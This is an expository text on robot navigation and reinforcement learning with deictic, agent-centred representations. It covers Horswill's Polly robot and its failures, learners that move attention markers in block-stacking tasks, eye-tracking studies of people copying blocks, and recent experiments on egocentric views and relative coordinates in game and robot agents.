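By Horswill's account, Polly was the fastest indoor robot guided by vision. It usually drove at about a metre a second, and the risk of falling over when it braked, rather than its computer, limited its speed. Its basic navigation had run for several hundred hours over more than a year, and by spring 1993 it had given more than a hundred tours. During that time people moved furniture, shampooed the carpets, replaced the lighting and built a small mountain range in part of the lab. Polly coped with these changes, although Horswill sometimes had to modify it slightly.

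Horswill filmed four tours on the night he first got the tour-offering system working, and three succeeded. He also ran five endurance tests, in which the robot drove laps for 45 minutes or more. Three went perfectly until somebody stopped the robot. Trouble with the motor base ended another after an hour and a half and about 30 laps, and contributed to ending the last one. He doubted that an overall failure rate would mean much for a robot that depends so heavily on its surroundings, so he recorded the ways it failed.

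Polly used a world model for route-finding but not for obstacle avoidance. The program stored a list of landmarks with rough coordinates, about a kilobyte in all, and the coordinates of the last landmark it had recognised. Like Toto, it therefore had a map and a record of its own place on it. The trials in other buildings and on other floors tested only obstacle avoidance and corridor following, because Polly had no maps of those places. Horswill changed no other settings for these trials.

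### What went wrong

In *Polly*, a short paper from 1993, Horswill reports that the robot could follow corridors on every floor he tried from the third to the eighth. It failed on the ninth floor and in the basement, which both had shiny linoleum. The table combines these trials and one at Brown University with problems on the seventh floor.

| Circumstances | What Polly did | What it had relied on |
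|---|---|---|
| Shiny linoleum | Braked for reflections of the ceiling lights, and could back into a wall | A floor without visible edges |
| Sunlight from office doors | Stopped and tried to find a way round the bright patch | A floor without visible edges |
| A boundary between carpets running along the corridor | Stayed in the strip between the boundary and the wall | A floor without visible edges |
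| Dim light and weak contrast at Brown | Sometimes drove into walls | Obstacles with visible edges |
| Objects as bright as the carpet | Did not detect them | Obstacles with visible edges |
| A person in front of a landmark, or a recent swerve round an obstacle | Missed the landmark | Seeing each landmark unobstructed from the same viewpoint |
| Water bottles moved in the kitchen doorway | No longer recognised the kitchen when heading west | A kitchen that looks the same every day |
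| Very narrow corridors at Brown | Backed into walls when turning at dead ends | Enough room to turn |

Most of these failures follow from the constraints in Horswill's derivation, and the first five from the background-texture constraint alone. He had anticipated one such failure and added a test for carpet boundaries straight across the robot's path. The ground-plane constraint caused no recorded failures, but Horswill was "not brave enough" to try a downward staircase at Brown.

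Polly avoided edges in the image, which on most days was the same as avoiding obstacles. When a patch of sun fell on empty carpet, though, Polly avoided the edges of the patch. In one such case it tried to go into an office and grazed the doorway.

Other failures involved several assumptions at once. Before the last endurance test, workmen had installed dimmer ceiling lights, which left a dark patch on the right side of one corridor. Polly's program treated very dark pixels as obstacles, so the robot veered left. It veered so gradually that the program still classed it as aligned with the corridor when the right-hand wall went out of view. A wall that disappeared while the robot was driving straight usually meant a turning, and the map had one nearby, at the elevator lobby. The program therefore updated the robot's position to the lobby and turned it right, which would have been correct there.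 Horswill tried making the program tolerate darker pixels. This fixed the error, but the robot then failed to stop for dark obstacles in dark places.

The signal for a dark floor, which helped identify the playroom, had a similar problem. On sunny days, light from an open office door at the end of another corridor overwhelmed the camera's automatic exposure and made the whole corridor look dark. Horswill dealt with this perceptual aliasing by adding to the map a second description of one of that corridor's landmarks, with a dark floor.

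When the program's recorded position was wrong, the robot usually overshot, turned round and recovered at the next landmark it recognised. The worst case was when the robot was at the western edge of the building but its recorded position was east of its goal. One process kept turning it west, towards the wall, and another kept turning it away because it was stuck. Horswill thought the program needed a way to detect that it was lost. The process for freeing a stuck robot could also fail in a corner, because it turned the robot only 45 degrees and the corridor follower then steered it back in.

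People caused problems too. Two of the four filmed tours had mistakes. In one, the visitor misheard the offer of a tour and stepped partly aside. The program treated any movement in the image at that moment as a wave of the foot, so it began a tour. Horswill noted that the program was right that the visitor wanted a tour, but "for the wrong reasons". In the other, the program confused an office with the playroom and turned into the printer alcove.

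Horswill had also assumed that people who worked in the lab would be tired of the robot and leave it alone, so anybody who stood in front of it would be a visitor. But visitors politely got out of its way, while people from the lab stood in front of it to test its limits. The signal for a person ahead never carried the information that the person was a visitor, yet it still triggered the offer of a tour. This assumption was false from the start, not made false by a change in the building.

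### Keeping the regularities in place

During the last endurance test, Horswill kept the robot from veering because of the shadow by placing an obstacle on the other side of the corridor. Closing the office doors ended the trouble with sunlight. In both cases, people changed the corridor so that the same program would work again.

*Lifeworld Analysis* treats this sort of upkeep as a normal part of activity. A *lifeworld* is an environment described by how its inhabitants customarily use it, so a cat and a cook in the same kitchen have different lifeworlds. Agre and Horswill list ways such customs make decisions easier. One is *background maintenance*, which means keeping up useful conditions without a particular goal in mind, for example by restocking the pantry or putting tools back where they belong.

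Suppose a cook always hangs the spatula on the same hook. The cook can then get it by reaching for the hook, without searching or keeping track of where it was last. In terms of situated automata theory, this habit excludes from the allowed states any in which the spatula is in the sink when it is needed. The agent's own behavior makes the background assumption true, and a cook who stopped putting things back would need a better memory or more time to look around.

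Toast is Agre and Horswill's simulated cook. They compare versions of it that have very different control structures and show that these share a common structure. The versions differ in their convention for recording the state of the task in the positions or conditions of objects. For example, one cook might move each egg to the right side of the stove once it is done, while another might leave the eggs in place and judge them by their appearance. Both follow the same rule of serving the eggs that are done, but they read the state of the task from different features of the kitchen. Only the first cook's method would fail if a helper rearranged the pans. Because Toast's kitchen is simulated, the program can show how such conventions simplify an agent, but not how reliably people in real kitchens keep to them.

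Tools also help, because a cook can usually return them to their normal state after any use, and a screwdriver is free again once the screw is in. An agent can therefore choose its next action without first scheduling its tools. Agre and Horswill note exceptions. A mixing bowl may have to hold its ingredients until the cook needs them, and a stove burner is occupied until the dish is ready. People mostly deal with this by having enough bowls and burners.

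Upkeep can also make visible something that no sensor could detect directly. Nobody can see whether an instrument is sterile, so hospital staff establish conventions that link sterility to things they can see. A tongue depressor wrapped in paper is clean, and one in the bin is dirty. The wrapper is a reliable sign only as long as everybody follows the routine, so staff have to keep washing and disinfecting even when there is no immediate need.

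Polly maintained one regularity itself. Its corridor follower tended to keep it near the middle of the corridor, so it approached each landmark from roughly the same viewpoint. The program could therefore recognise the kitchen by comparing the current image with a stored image of 16 by 12 pixels. This worked on eighteen of twenty approaches, as long as nobody moved the water bottles. Polly relied on people to put the bottles back and to close the office doors.

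## Learning to stack blocks with markers

Agre, Chapman, Brooks and Horswill worked out by hand how their systems should respond to what they sensed. Chapman's one attempt at a learning program had failed, and he suspected that a learner would have trouble learning to use visual operators. Researchers at the University of Rochester worked on this problem by combining markers with reinforcement learning.

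In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to get more of them. Many methods do this by learning *action values*. The action value $Q(s,a)$ estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acts as well as it can, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the agent corrects its estimate:

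$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes picks one at random, in case it has underrated the others. It doesn't need a world model, because it observes $s'$ instead of predicting it.

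Deictic representation seems ideal for this kind of learning. If the agent stores a value for every arrangement of named blocks, the number of values grows very rapidly as blocks are added. Storing values only for the information a few markers provide keeps that number constant, and what the agent learns about the-block-I-am-looking-at transfers automatically to other blocks.

### A learner that moves its own markers

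Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, gave a simulated robot the task of picking up a green block, which might have other blocks on top of it. The robot had two markers. It could grasp or place blocks only at its action marker, and used its attention marker only to gather information. For each marked object, the robot received the colour and shape, the number of blocks stacked above, and whether the object was on the table or in its hand. Its full input, which also included a few facts about the whole scene and the alignment of the markers, was 20 bits. Of the robot's 14 actions, 12 moved a marker, for example to something red or to the top of a stack.

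The robot therefore had to learn where to look as well as what to do. Suppose both markers are on a blue block, which is on top of another block. The robot should pick up the blue block if the one underneath is green, but leave it alone if the green block is in another stack. The 20 bits are the same in both cases, so this is perceptual aliasing, as with Toto's look-alike corridors.

Whitehead and Ballard used the term more broadly, for whenever two different situations look the same. They showed that this can mislead a learner even when the same action is right in both situations. Their example has seven positions in a row, numbered 0 to 6, followed by a goal worth 5,000. The agent should always move right. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, position 5 is truly worth 4,000 and position 2 is worth 2,048.

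Now suppose that positions 2 and 5 look the same, so the agent keeps a single value $v$ for both. If it always moves right, it passes through each of them once per trial, and $v$ settles at the average of what follows. Position 5 leads to position 6, worth 5,000, which contributes $0.8 \times 5{,}000 = 4{,}000$. Position 2 leads through positions 3 and 4 back to the shared view, which contributes $0.8^3 v$. So

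$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(4{,}000 + 0.512\,v\right) \approx 2{,}688.$$

Position 4 comes one step before the shared view, so its value is $0.8 \times 2{,}688$, or about 2,150. At position 3, the agent compares 2,688 on its left with 2,150 on its right and turns back. The agent then visits position 5 less often, so the shared value falls and moving right looks better again. When the agent moves right again, the shared value recovers and the cycle repeats. Whitehead and Ballard found that such a learner moves away from the best policy even if it starts with that policy.

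### Avoiding ambiguous views

Their remedy was to make the robot look around before acting and learn which views to trust:

1. After each action with the action marker, the robot makes four moves with its attention marker, which gives it up to five views of the same scene.
2. It compares the action values for all these views and normally takes the action with the highest one. The view that supplied this value gets the lion's share of the credit or blame, so the method is called the *lion algorithm*.
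3. If the result is worse than the value predicted, the robot resets that value to zero. Otherwise it corrects the value in the usual way.

The value of an ambiguous view averages over different situations, so it is eventually too high for one of them, as with the shared view at position 2. The robot then stops relying on that view, whereas a view that identifies the situation can keep its value. In the block task, the robot learned to put its attention marker on the green block, because the number of blocks above that block shows how much clearing remains.

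Whitehead and Ballard ran the robot through 1,000 random piles of four blocks, and repeated this 200 times. At first it nearly always gave up after the limit of 30 actions. It improved at once on piles where the green block was clear, after 10 to 20 trials when one block covered it, and after 70 to 80 trials when three did. By the end it failed on fewer than 5 per cent of piles overall, but on about 10 per cent of the hardest ones. When they scattered up to 20 more blocks around, the robot did only slightly worse. Deictic representation was meant to have this benefit, since a learner with a name for every block would have had far more to take in.

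However, the method requires a deterministic world, because bad luck would otherwise make the reward predicted from even a trustworthy view look too high. It also requires every situation to have at least one view that identifies it. *Reinforcement learning of non-Markov decision processes* points out that several related methods share this second requirement.

Whitehead and Ballard acknowledged that their robot could not learn to spell "fruitcake", even with the four markers that were enough for Chapman's hand-built block stacker. Four markers cannot show that all nine letters are correct. Chapman's program did not have to see that they were, because it finished when it ran out of letters to copy. The lion algorithm can use only what the robot can see now, so it also cannot learn tasks that require memory. Whitehead and Ballard give the example of a bus driver who hears the bell and has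 to remember it until the next stop.

### Using recent history

Andrew McCallum, also at Rochester, replaced one of the learner's two markers with a memory. With a single marker, the solution is to look at the green block, look at the top of its stack, pick up the block there, look at the table, put the block down and look at the green block again. Twice, the learner is looking at a non-green block with its hand empty. The first time it should pick the block up, and the second time it should look back at the green one. The learner can't avoid this ambiguity by moving the marker, but it can resolve it by remembering whether it last looked up the stack or put a block down.

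McCallum (1995), in *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State*, presented a method that adds memory only where it helps. The learner stores its experiences in order and sorts them with a tree. The first branches depend on the current observation, the next on the last action, the next on the observation before that, and so on. The tree starts with only the first set of branches, and the learner adds deeper ones when a statistical test shows that the extra history makes a difference to the rewards that follow.

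McCallum, in *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, argued that this solution was more efficient than a second marker. The second marker had nearly doubled the number of bits the learner received at every step, although the ambiguity it addressed mattered at only one. A designer who adds markers also has to know in advance how many the task requires, which often means knowing the solution.

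A later version of the method could ignore parts of the current observation as well. McCallum tested it in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* on a simulated driver weaving through trucks on a four-lane highway. The driver could look ahead in its own lane or the lane to its left or right, look behind, or move into whichever lane it was looking at. That last action is deictic, because its effect depends on where the driver is looking. There were more than 2,500 possible sensor readings, and the task sometimes required remembering three steps. A table covering every three-step history would have needed $2{,}500^3$ entries, or more than 15 billion. The method distinguished 143 situations, and the resulting policy beat one that an expert had spent two hours writing.

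These results suggested that markers worked well with a little memory. But McCallum had helped the block learner by having it sometimes follow a teacher's policy, and he had chosen its actions to suit the task.

### Markers against names

Kaelbling, who designed Gapps, and three colleagues wanted to know whether markers would help a learner that had no such assistance, and expected that they would. *Learning with Deictic Representation* (Finney, Gardiol and colleagues, 2002) compared markers with named blocks on the green-block task. A shorter account of the experiments, put online in 2013, is titled *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (Finney, Gardiol and Oates).

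They used two layouts. In the first, a red block sat on a green block, on a table three blocks long. The second added a blue block as a distraction. Three kinds of learner tried to pick up the green block:

- With *focused deixis*, the learner had a focus and one other marker. It received the colour of the block in focus, whether that block was in its hand, and whether the other marker was on a neighbouring block.
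- With *wide deixis*, it received this kind of information about both marked blocks.
- With *named blocks*, it received the colour and position of every block and the name of the block underneath. The experimenters reassigned the names at random after each success.

The marker learners could move the focus one step, send it to a colour, move either marker to the other's position, pick up the block in focus, or put down what they were holding. The named learner could pick up any uncovered block by name, wherever its hand was.

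The number of underlying states depends on how the blocks can be arranged and how names or markers can be assigned to them. The first layout allows 12 arrangements. It has five blocks if the table counts as one, so there are $5! = 120$ ways to name them and $5^2 = 25$ ways to place two markers. Two yes-or-no facts, such as whether the hand is full, multiply each total by four.

| | Red and green blocks | With the blue block |
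|---|---|---|
| Arrangements | 12 | 60 |
| States with markers | 1,200 | 8,640 |
| States with names | 5,760 | 172,800 |
| Possible observations, focused deixis | 512 | 512 |
| Possible observations, wide deixis | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Possible observations, named blocks | about 10 billion | about 3 trillion |

By these counts, the marker learners had a much smaller problem, and the blue block should have widened their advantage. The observation counts for both approaches include many combinations that could never occur.

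One disadvantage of markers was that the task took more actions. The best policy with names took four: pick up the red block, move the hand, put the block down and pick up the green one. The best policy with markers took nine, because the learner had to find the green block, move its focus up to the top of the stack, and return to the green block after clearing it. The longer report gives six actions as the best case, which a learner can achieve by looking straight for the red block. That shortcut works only because the red block is always on top of the green one. A learner that used it would seem to be uncovering the green block, but it would still move the red block if a blue one were on top instead.

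Finney and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. One used neural networks to estimate action values from the current observation and a fixed number of earlier observations and actions. The other was based on Chapman and Kaelbling's G algorithm and grew a tree, much as McCallum's method did. They paused learning every 200 steps and measured the reward over the next 100, as a share of what each learner's best policy would earn.

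With neural networks, the named learner did better than both marker learners in the first layout. Adding the blue block made the marker learners worse and widened the gap between them and the named learner, although their task and possible observations had not changed. With trees, the marker learners improved faster at first but never did as well as the named learner did with neural networks. The named learner made no progress with trees.

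The test probably exaggerated the gap. One action in ten was still random during the measurements, so a nine-action sequence would avoid random choices only about 39 per cent of the time ($0.9^9$), compared with 66 per cent for a four-action sequence. Even with a perfect policy, a marker learner would have lost more of its possible score. But this can't explain why the blue block made things worse, since both sequences stayed the same length.

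### Losing the focus

To find the cause, Finney and colleagues had agents act at random and counted the steps until they picked up the green block, averaging 10,000 trials for each layout. As blue blocks were added, the number of steps grew far faster with markers than with names. The gap remained when the agent that used names was given a task that took seven actions, so the length of the solution was not the main reason. Removing the two actions that moved one marker to the other also made little difference.

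Changing the action for picking up a block did make a difference. Originally, the agent picked up the exact block in focus, and failed if anything was on top of it. In the new version, it picked up the top block of whichever stack the focus was in. When Finney and colleagues made this change and also removed the two marker-moving actions, the random agent's time grew at about the same rate as with names. When they trained neural networks with the new actions, the marker learners were about as fast as the named learner in the first layout and slightly faster in the second.

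The original action was hard to learn because its result depended on where the focus was, which the learner could not observe directly. The learner's observations included the colour of the block in focus but not which stack the block was in. A single random move could shift the focus, after which the same action had a different result. The learner lacked a self-model in this respect, since the missing information was about its own attention. Adding blocks made the problem worse because the focus could then be in more places.

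The new actions also allowed a simple policy that needs no memory: look at the green block, pick up the top of its stack, look at the table, put the block down, and repeat. This policy isn't optimal. In the simulation, looking at the table moves the focus to a random part of it, so the learner will sometimes put the red block straight back on the green one.

Finney and colleagues were dissatisfied with this fix because they had wanted general-purpose actions that would suit any task with blocks, and they got the markers to work by making the focus matter less. They noted that earlier successes on this task had also depended on senses and actions closely fitted to it, or on a teacher. Whitehead and Ballard's robot, for instance, could sense how many blocks were on top of the green one. Ginsberg had made the same complaint about the sensors in Nilsson's solution to the fruitcake problem.

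### When history does not help

Memory cannot always make up for not knowing where the focus is. In their longer report, Finney and colleagues discovered this when they tried to build an ideal tree by hand, having assumed that a learner could resolve any ambiguity by looking far enough back. If the learner has just looked up from the green block and sees a red one, the red block is covering the green one. But if it was looking at the table and then moved its focus to a red block, that block could be on the green one or already out of the way, and the learner's history may not show which.

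The learner could tell the two situations apart by looking down from the red block. But it will do this reliably only after learning that looking down is worthwhile, and it can't learn that until it can tell the situations apart. Finney and colleagues concluded that past actions and observations "are not useful data *until* a good policy is available". Whitehead and Ballard had described the same circular problem. Their robot overcame it by solving easy piles first, whereas every trial in Finney and colleagues' experiments began with the green block covered.

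The trees also kept growing until they reached a limit of 10,000 nodes, which the experimenters had set to avoid running out of memory. One reason was that many histories lead to the same situation. Looking up from the green block has the same result as looking down, then up, then up again, but the tree had a separate branch for each history, so the learner had to learn about each one separately. The learner could then adopt different policies on different branches, and needed still more branches to predict the rewards of those policies. When Finney and colleagues held the policy fixed, the trees stayed small.

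This difficulty follows from Agre's view that an agent's habits tie the-cup-I-am-drinking-from to a particular cup. A learner that acts partly at random does not have those habits yet, so the-block-I-am-looking-at can be almost any block for almost any reason. The learner has to acquire both the habits and the responses, which Pengi's designers built together, and each is of little use without the other.

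### How people copy blocks

People who already know a task rely heavily on looking. In *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997) tracked people's eyes as they copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. The display had the model pattern, a supply of blocks and a workspace for the copy. The only instruction was to work as fast as possible.

Somebody who memorised the pattern two blocks at a time, well within the limits of visual memory, could have finished with four looks at the model, but people sometimes looked 18 times. The most common sequence for all seven people in the main experiment was also the slowest. They looked at the model, picked up a block, looked at the model again and then put the block down. Ballard and colleagues interpreted the first look as finding out the block's colour and the second as finding out its position.

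| Sequence for one block | Time | What the person has to remember beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Model, pick up, model, put down | 3 seconds | Nothing |
| Pick up, model, put down | 2.5 seconds | Colour |
| Model, pick up, put down | 2 seconds | Position |
| Pick up, put down | 1.5 seconds | Colour and position |

Ballard and colleagues tested whether people were only checking their work while the hand caught up with the eyes. They made all the blocks the same colour, so that people could remember whole shapes. Looks at the model fell from 1.3 per block to 0.7, which suggests that most of the extra looks had been for gathering information. When the experimenters moved the model and the copy 70 degrees apart, so that looking took more effort, the figure fell from 1.3 to 1.0. People can therefore remember more of the pattern, and do so when looking is harder.

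In another experiment, with three people, the colour of a block in the model sometimes changed while the person's eyes were moving towards it. If the colour changed before they had picked up the next block, they looked at the model only about 50 milliseconds longer than usual, even though they had already looked at it several times. If they were already holding a block of the old colour, they looked 129 milliseconds longer. Even then they mostly did not notice the change, and put the block where another of its colour belonged. They seem to have kept a colour in mind only while they needed it.

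Ballard and colleagues also suggested why a brain might use few pointers, their term for what the eyes or a marker provide. If a task takes $s$ steps, and each step applies one of $V$ routines to one of $M$ pointers, there are about $(MV)^s$ sequences to search for a solution, so having fewer pointers shrinks the search. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, and relying on looking adds steps, as it did for the people copying blocks and for Finney and colleagues' learners. The eye-tracking results are good evidence that skilled people use something like deictic representation, but they do not show that it makes a skill easier to acquire, because the people in these experiments knew from the start what to look for and where to find it.

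### Memory that the learner controls

Before the 2002 experiments, *Learning Policies with External Memory* had described a learner that can set bits of its own memory as one of its actions. For example, a cart that travels between a loading point and an unloading point needs only one bit to remember its direction. Recurrent neural networks learn what to carry from one step to the next during ordinary training, so they need neither a fixed window of history nor a tree with a branch for every possible history. Designers now commonly use them for agents that learn from agent-centred views, which has made memory much less of an obstacle than it was in 2002.

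Such a network can still remember only what the agent has looked at, so the agent has to explore well enough to find the useful information. Finney and colleagues proposed using markers alongside a world model rather than in place of one. The learner would model how the world changes, including the parts it could not currently see, and keep deictic names for the objects in the model.

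## Agent-centred observations in reinforcement learning

Few reinforcement learning agents today have markers, but many receive agent-centred observations. A robot may see through a camera on its body, or a game screen may scroll so that the player's figure stays in the middle. Like deictic representation, this kind of input presents things relative to the agent, but it usually doesn't identify them by their role in what the agent is doing.

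The original name, indexical-functional representation, covered two ideas. Input is indexical if it depends on where the agent is, as "three metres to my left" does. It is functional if it identifies things by their role in what the agent is doing, as the-bee-I-am-attacking does. If an agent received each bee's distance and direction from the penguin, its input would be indexical, but the policy would still have to select the bee to attack. Input can also be functional without being indexical, as when a program gives the target's position as column 8, row 3.

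The indexical and functional halves of deictic representation help with different kinds of transfer. If an agent observes where a cup is relative to itself, which is the indexical half, what it learns at one table applies at another. Agre's passive transfer from one cup to another depends on the functional half, because an agent with only a camera still has to recognise the new cup as something to drink from.

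### An empty grid

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal in a different cell of an empty 10 by 10 grid. There are $100 \times 99 = 9{,}900$ possible pairs of positions, and a learner that keeps a table of world-centred observations needs an entry for each. An agent-centred observation can be just the displacement from the agent to the goal. Each of its two components runs from −9 to 9, so there are only $19^2 - 1 = 360$ possible displacements. The displacement is enough for a shortest-path policy, because the agent can move east or west until it is in the goal's column, then north or south until it reaches the goal.

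The saving depends on the displacement, because $(d_x, d_y)$ stands for $(10-|d_x|)(10-|d_y|)$ pairs of positions. What the agent learns applies to 90 pairs when the goal is one cell to its east, but to only one pair when the agent and the goal are in opposite corners.

Suppose each quarter of the grid is a room and the agent must go to the north-east one. It observes only its displacement from a chair, which people move between trials. When the agent is three cells west of the chair, the right action depends on where the chair is. If the chair is in column 9 of row 8, counting from the south-west corner, the agent is in column 6, already in the north-east room, and should stop. If the chair is in column 5 of the same row, the agent is in column 2 and should go east. The observation is the same in both cases, so this is perceptual aliasing, which more training will not remove.

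Displacement from the north-east corner of the grid would work because the corner never moves, but it is only the agent's map position written differently. For this task the agent needs to know where it is in the world, and a relation to a movable object can't provide that.

### Skills that work in more than one task

Konidaris and Barto (2007), in *Building Portable Options*, tried to combine the benefits of two kinds of description. An *option* is a skill that a reinforcement learning agent can use as a single action, such as "go to the key". Agents usually learn options in *problem-space*, the description they use to solve the current task, so an option learned in one building is useless in another with a different layout. Konidaris and Barto instead had agents learn options in *agent-space*, which consists of features that are present in every task and mean the same thing in each.

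Their test worlds were series of rooms with doors, locks and keys that gave off light of different colours. The agent had twelve light sensors, one for each of three colours on each of its four sides. These readings formed the agent-space. The problem-space included the room number and the agent's coordinates in the room. An agent that learned to reach a key by following its light could use the same skill in a room of another size, whereas a skill stored as coordinates would lead it to where the key had been in the old room.

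The agent-space skills transferred, but agents performed best when they also had problem-space skills, as the grid example would suggest, since coordinates distinguish places that may look alike to the sensors. The colours also made the input partly functional, because Konidaris and Barto had already sorted the objects by use. The agent did not have to discover that two differently shaped things were both keys.

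Later work applied the same division to planning. In *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning*, James, Rosman and Konidaris had agents learn symbols from egocentric observations, along with rules for what each skill does in terms of those symbols. The agents could carry both from task to task. James and colleagues proved that the symbols and rules are sufficient for planning, but only once the agent has connected the symbols to information about the particular problem. For example, a rule that going through a door leads to another room is portable, but a plan also has to specify which room.

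### One task, three viewpoints

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) tested whether an agent's viewpoint affects how well it combines things it has learned separately. The agent learned to lift ten objects on instruction and to put three of them on a bed. The test was to put the other seven on the bed, which it had never done.

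The researchers ran the task in a simulated three-dimensional room, which the agent saw in first person, and in a 9-by-9 grid. In one version of the grid, the agent saw the whole room from above, and in another it saw a 5-by-5 window that moved with it. They trained five copies of the agent in each condition.

| Viewpoint | Accuracy on practised objects | Accuracy on the other seven |
|---|---|---|
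| Grid, fixed view of the whole room | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Grid, window centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Three-dimensional room, first person | 0.99 | 0.63 |

The moving window accounts for most of the difference between the fixed grid and the three-dimensional room. But it also hid part of the room, which might have helped by forcing the agent to remember more. Hill and colleagues tested this with a moving window large enough to keep everything in view, and accuracy was 0.64. The benefit therefore came from keeping the agent at the same place in its own image, not from hiding part of the room.

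In a simpler task, agents had to find an object whose combination of colour and shape they had not met in training. Accuracy was 0.97 in a three-dimensional room and 0.91 in a grid with a fixed view, a difference that could easily be chance with so few agents. The viewpoint seems to have mattered more when the agent had to carry things around. In both tasks, the functional part came from the instruction, which named the object to deal with, and the viewpoint contributed only the indexical part.

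### Turning, centring and cropping a game

Hill and colleagues' moving window kept north at the top. In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) also rotated the view so that the player's figure always faced up, and rotated the agent's actions to match. They tested every workable combination of rotating the view, centring it on the figure, and cropping it to the figure's surroundings. The table gives the percentage of unseen levels that the agents won.

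| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Boulderdash | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed map | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 49.0 |
| Turned | 70.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Centred | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 86.1 |
| Centred and turned | 49.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 55.1 |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 90.7 |
| Centred, turned and cropped | 62.9 | 22.0 | 1.0 | 86.4 |

In Simple Zelda, the figure starts in the middle of an open map and has to get a key and reach a door. Both were on the left in every training level and on the right in every test level. Agents with the fixed map won all the training levels but none of the test levels, because they had learned to go left, which in training also took them to the key.

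Centring the view on the agent hardly helped, because a key to the right of the figure was still new to it. In terms of the 10 by 10 grid, such an agent has practised only the displacements that point west. An agent-centred observation saves practice only on displacements the agent has already met. Turning the view to match the figure's heading made the difference, because a key to the left of a figure facing left then looks the same as a key to the right of a figure facing right.

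At first, turning the view did not work either, because one detail still carried world-centred information. The little picture of the figure turned with the view, so its orientation showed which way the map had originally faced, and the agents kept heading for the original left. Ye and colleagues replaced the picture with a plain square, which improved results on unseen levels in every experiment.

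Elsewhere the results were mixed. In Zelda, which adds walls and enemies, the best agents still lost more than three-quarters of the unseen levels after training on five. In Solarfox, where a ship that never stops has to avoid the edges of the map, rotating the view alone reduced wins from 49 per cent to 1.5 per cent. In Boulderdash, no view helped much. The player has to collect ten diamonds before leaving, and Ye and colleagues suspected that the agents failed because the screen did not show how many they had collected, information that no change of view would add.

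### Cameras on the robot's hand

A robot arm's camera can similarly be mounted on its wrist or fixed in the room. *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands* (Hsu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares the two in a simulated task of picking up a cube. It then tests the robots with the table at a different height, with other objects around the cube, or with a new pattern on the table.

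Under these changes, robots trained by imitation succeeded 92 per cent of the time with the hand camera and 64 per cent with the fixed one. With reinforcement learning, the success rates were 95 and 47 per cent. A real arm trained on 360 demonstrations of picking up a sponge succeeded 85 per cent of the time with either camera in the training conditions. After the changes, its success rate was 52 per cent with the hand camera and 20 per cent with the fixed one. If the table, the cube and the hand are all raised by ten centimetres, the cube looks much the same from the hand camera, but everything moves in the fixed camera's image.

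The hand camera did not always help. Robots with either camera learned to ignore new distractions if they had seen red, green and blue ones in training. In two of six further tasks, the target could start outside the hand camera's view, and robots with only that camera did worse than those with the fixed camera, both in training and on new positions. In one of these tasks, the robot learned to move its hand away to widen its view, using an action to get information as Whitehead and Ballard's block learner had to.

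Adding the fixed camera solved the visibility problem, but in tasks where the hand camera's view was already sufficient, it could reduce robots' success on new positions. Across the six tasks, average success on new positions was 70 per cent with the hand camera alone, 56 per cent with the fixed camera alone and 67 per cent with both. When Hsu and colleagues limited how much information the network could take from the fixed camera, success with both rose to 84 per cent. They inferred that the network had been relying on incidental features of the training scenes, many of which were visible in the fixed camera's images.

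### Relative coordinates in recent game agents

The strongest recent evidence on games comes from Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents received a list of objects with the type, position and velocity of each, instead of an image. As with Pengi, the program looked these up in the game's own data. In one condition the positions were screen coordinates. In the other, the program subtracted the position and velocity of one chosen object, the *anchor*, which in the Atari games was the player's figure. If the whole scene shifts by $b$, the shift cancels:

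$$(p_i + b) - (p_{\text{anchor}} + b) = p_i - p_{\text{anchor}}.$$

Relative coordinates raised a transformer network's combined score on 13 Atari games from 0.54 to 1.10, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. They raised a simpler network's score from 0.62 to 0.77. Shifting the screen cut the transformer's score by about half with absolute coordinates and by 1 per cent with relative ones. Subtracting the agent's position cancels the shift, so this test mainly shows how heavily the agent with absolute coordinates had relied on where things were on the screen. Changes to the games themselves, such as removing a shield or moving the ice floes, are more informative. They cut the transformer's score by 30 per cent with absolute coordinates and by 4 per cent with relative ones.

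These results support Hill and colleagues' conclusion that a constant viewpoint helps even when it hides nothing, since both agents had the same list of objects. They also support Ye and colleagues' finding that the benefit depends on the game. A few games, especially Asterix, account for much of the transformer's larger gain. It gained almost nothing in Freeway and Frostbite, and showed no clear gain in Kangaroo. In Pong its score fell from 18 to 13, possibly because the paddle's height on the screen is useful there. When Derstroff and colleagues moved the trained agents to the second level of Ms. Pac-Man, the transformer with relative coordinates fell from 2,449 points to 214. The subtraction doesn't help there because the new level is not a shifted copy of the old one.

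### What to measure from

Another experiment by Derstroff and colleagues separates the indexical part of Agre and Chapman's idea from the functional part. In a game called Tag, the player must catch a moving target among five distractors that look the same except for a type label. The experimenters trained the transformer with four different anchors and counted its catches in 500 steps.

| Positions measured from | Catches |
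|---|---|
| The player | 22.4 |
| The target | 20.7 |
| A fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| A distractor | 0.7 |
| The frame of the arena (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 |

All four anchors make the agent immune to shifts of the whole scene, so immunity can't explain why two of them worked and two did not. The two that worked were the objects whose relation to each other determines what the agent should do next. If the task were to reach the north-east room, a fixed landmark would be the right anchor instead. The researchers picked the anchor by hand in Tag and in every other game they tried. This is a functional judgement, and the designers made it rather than the agent, much as Pengi's designers chose its entities.

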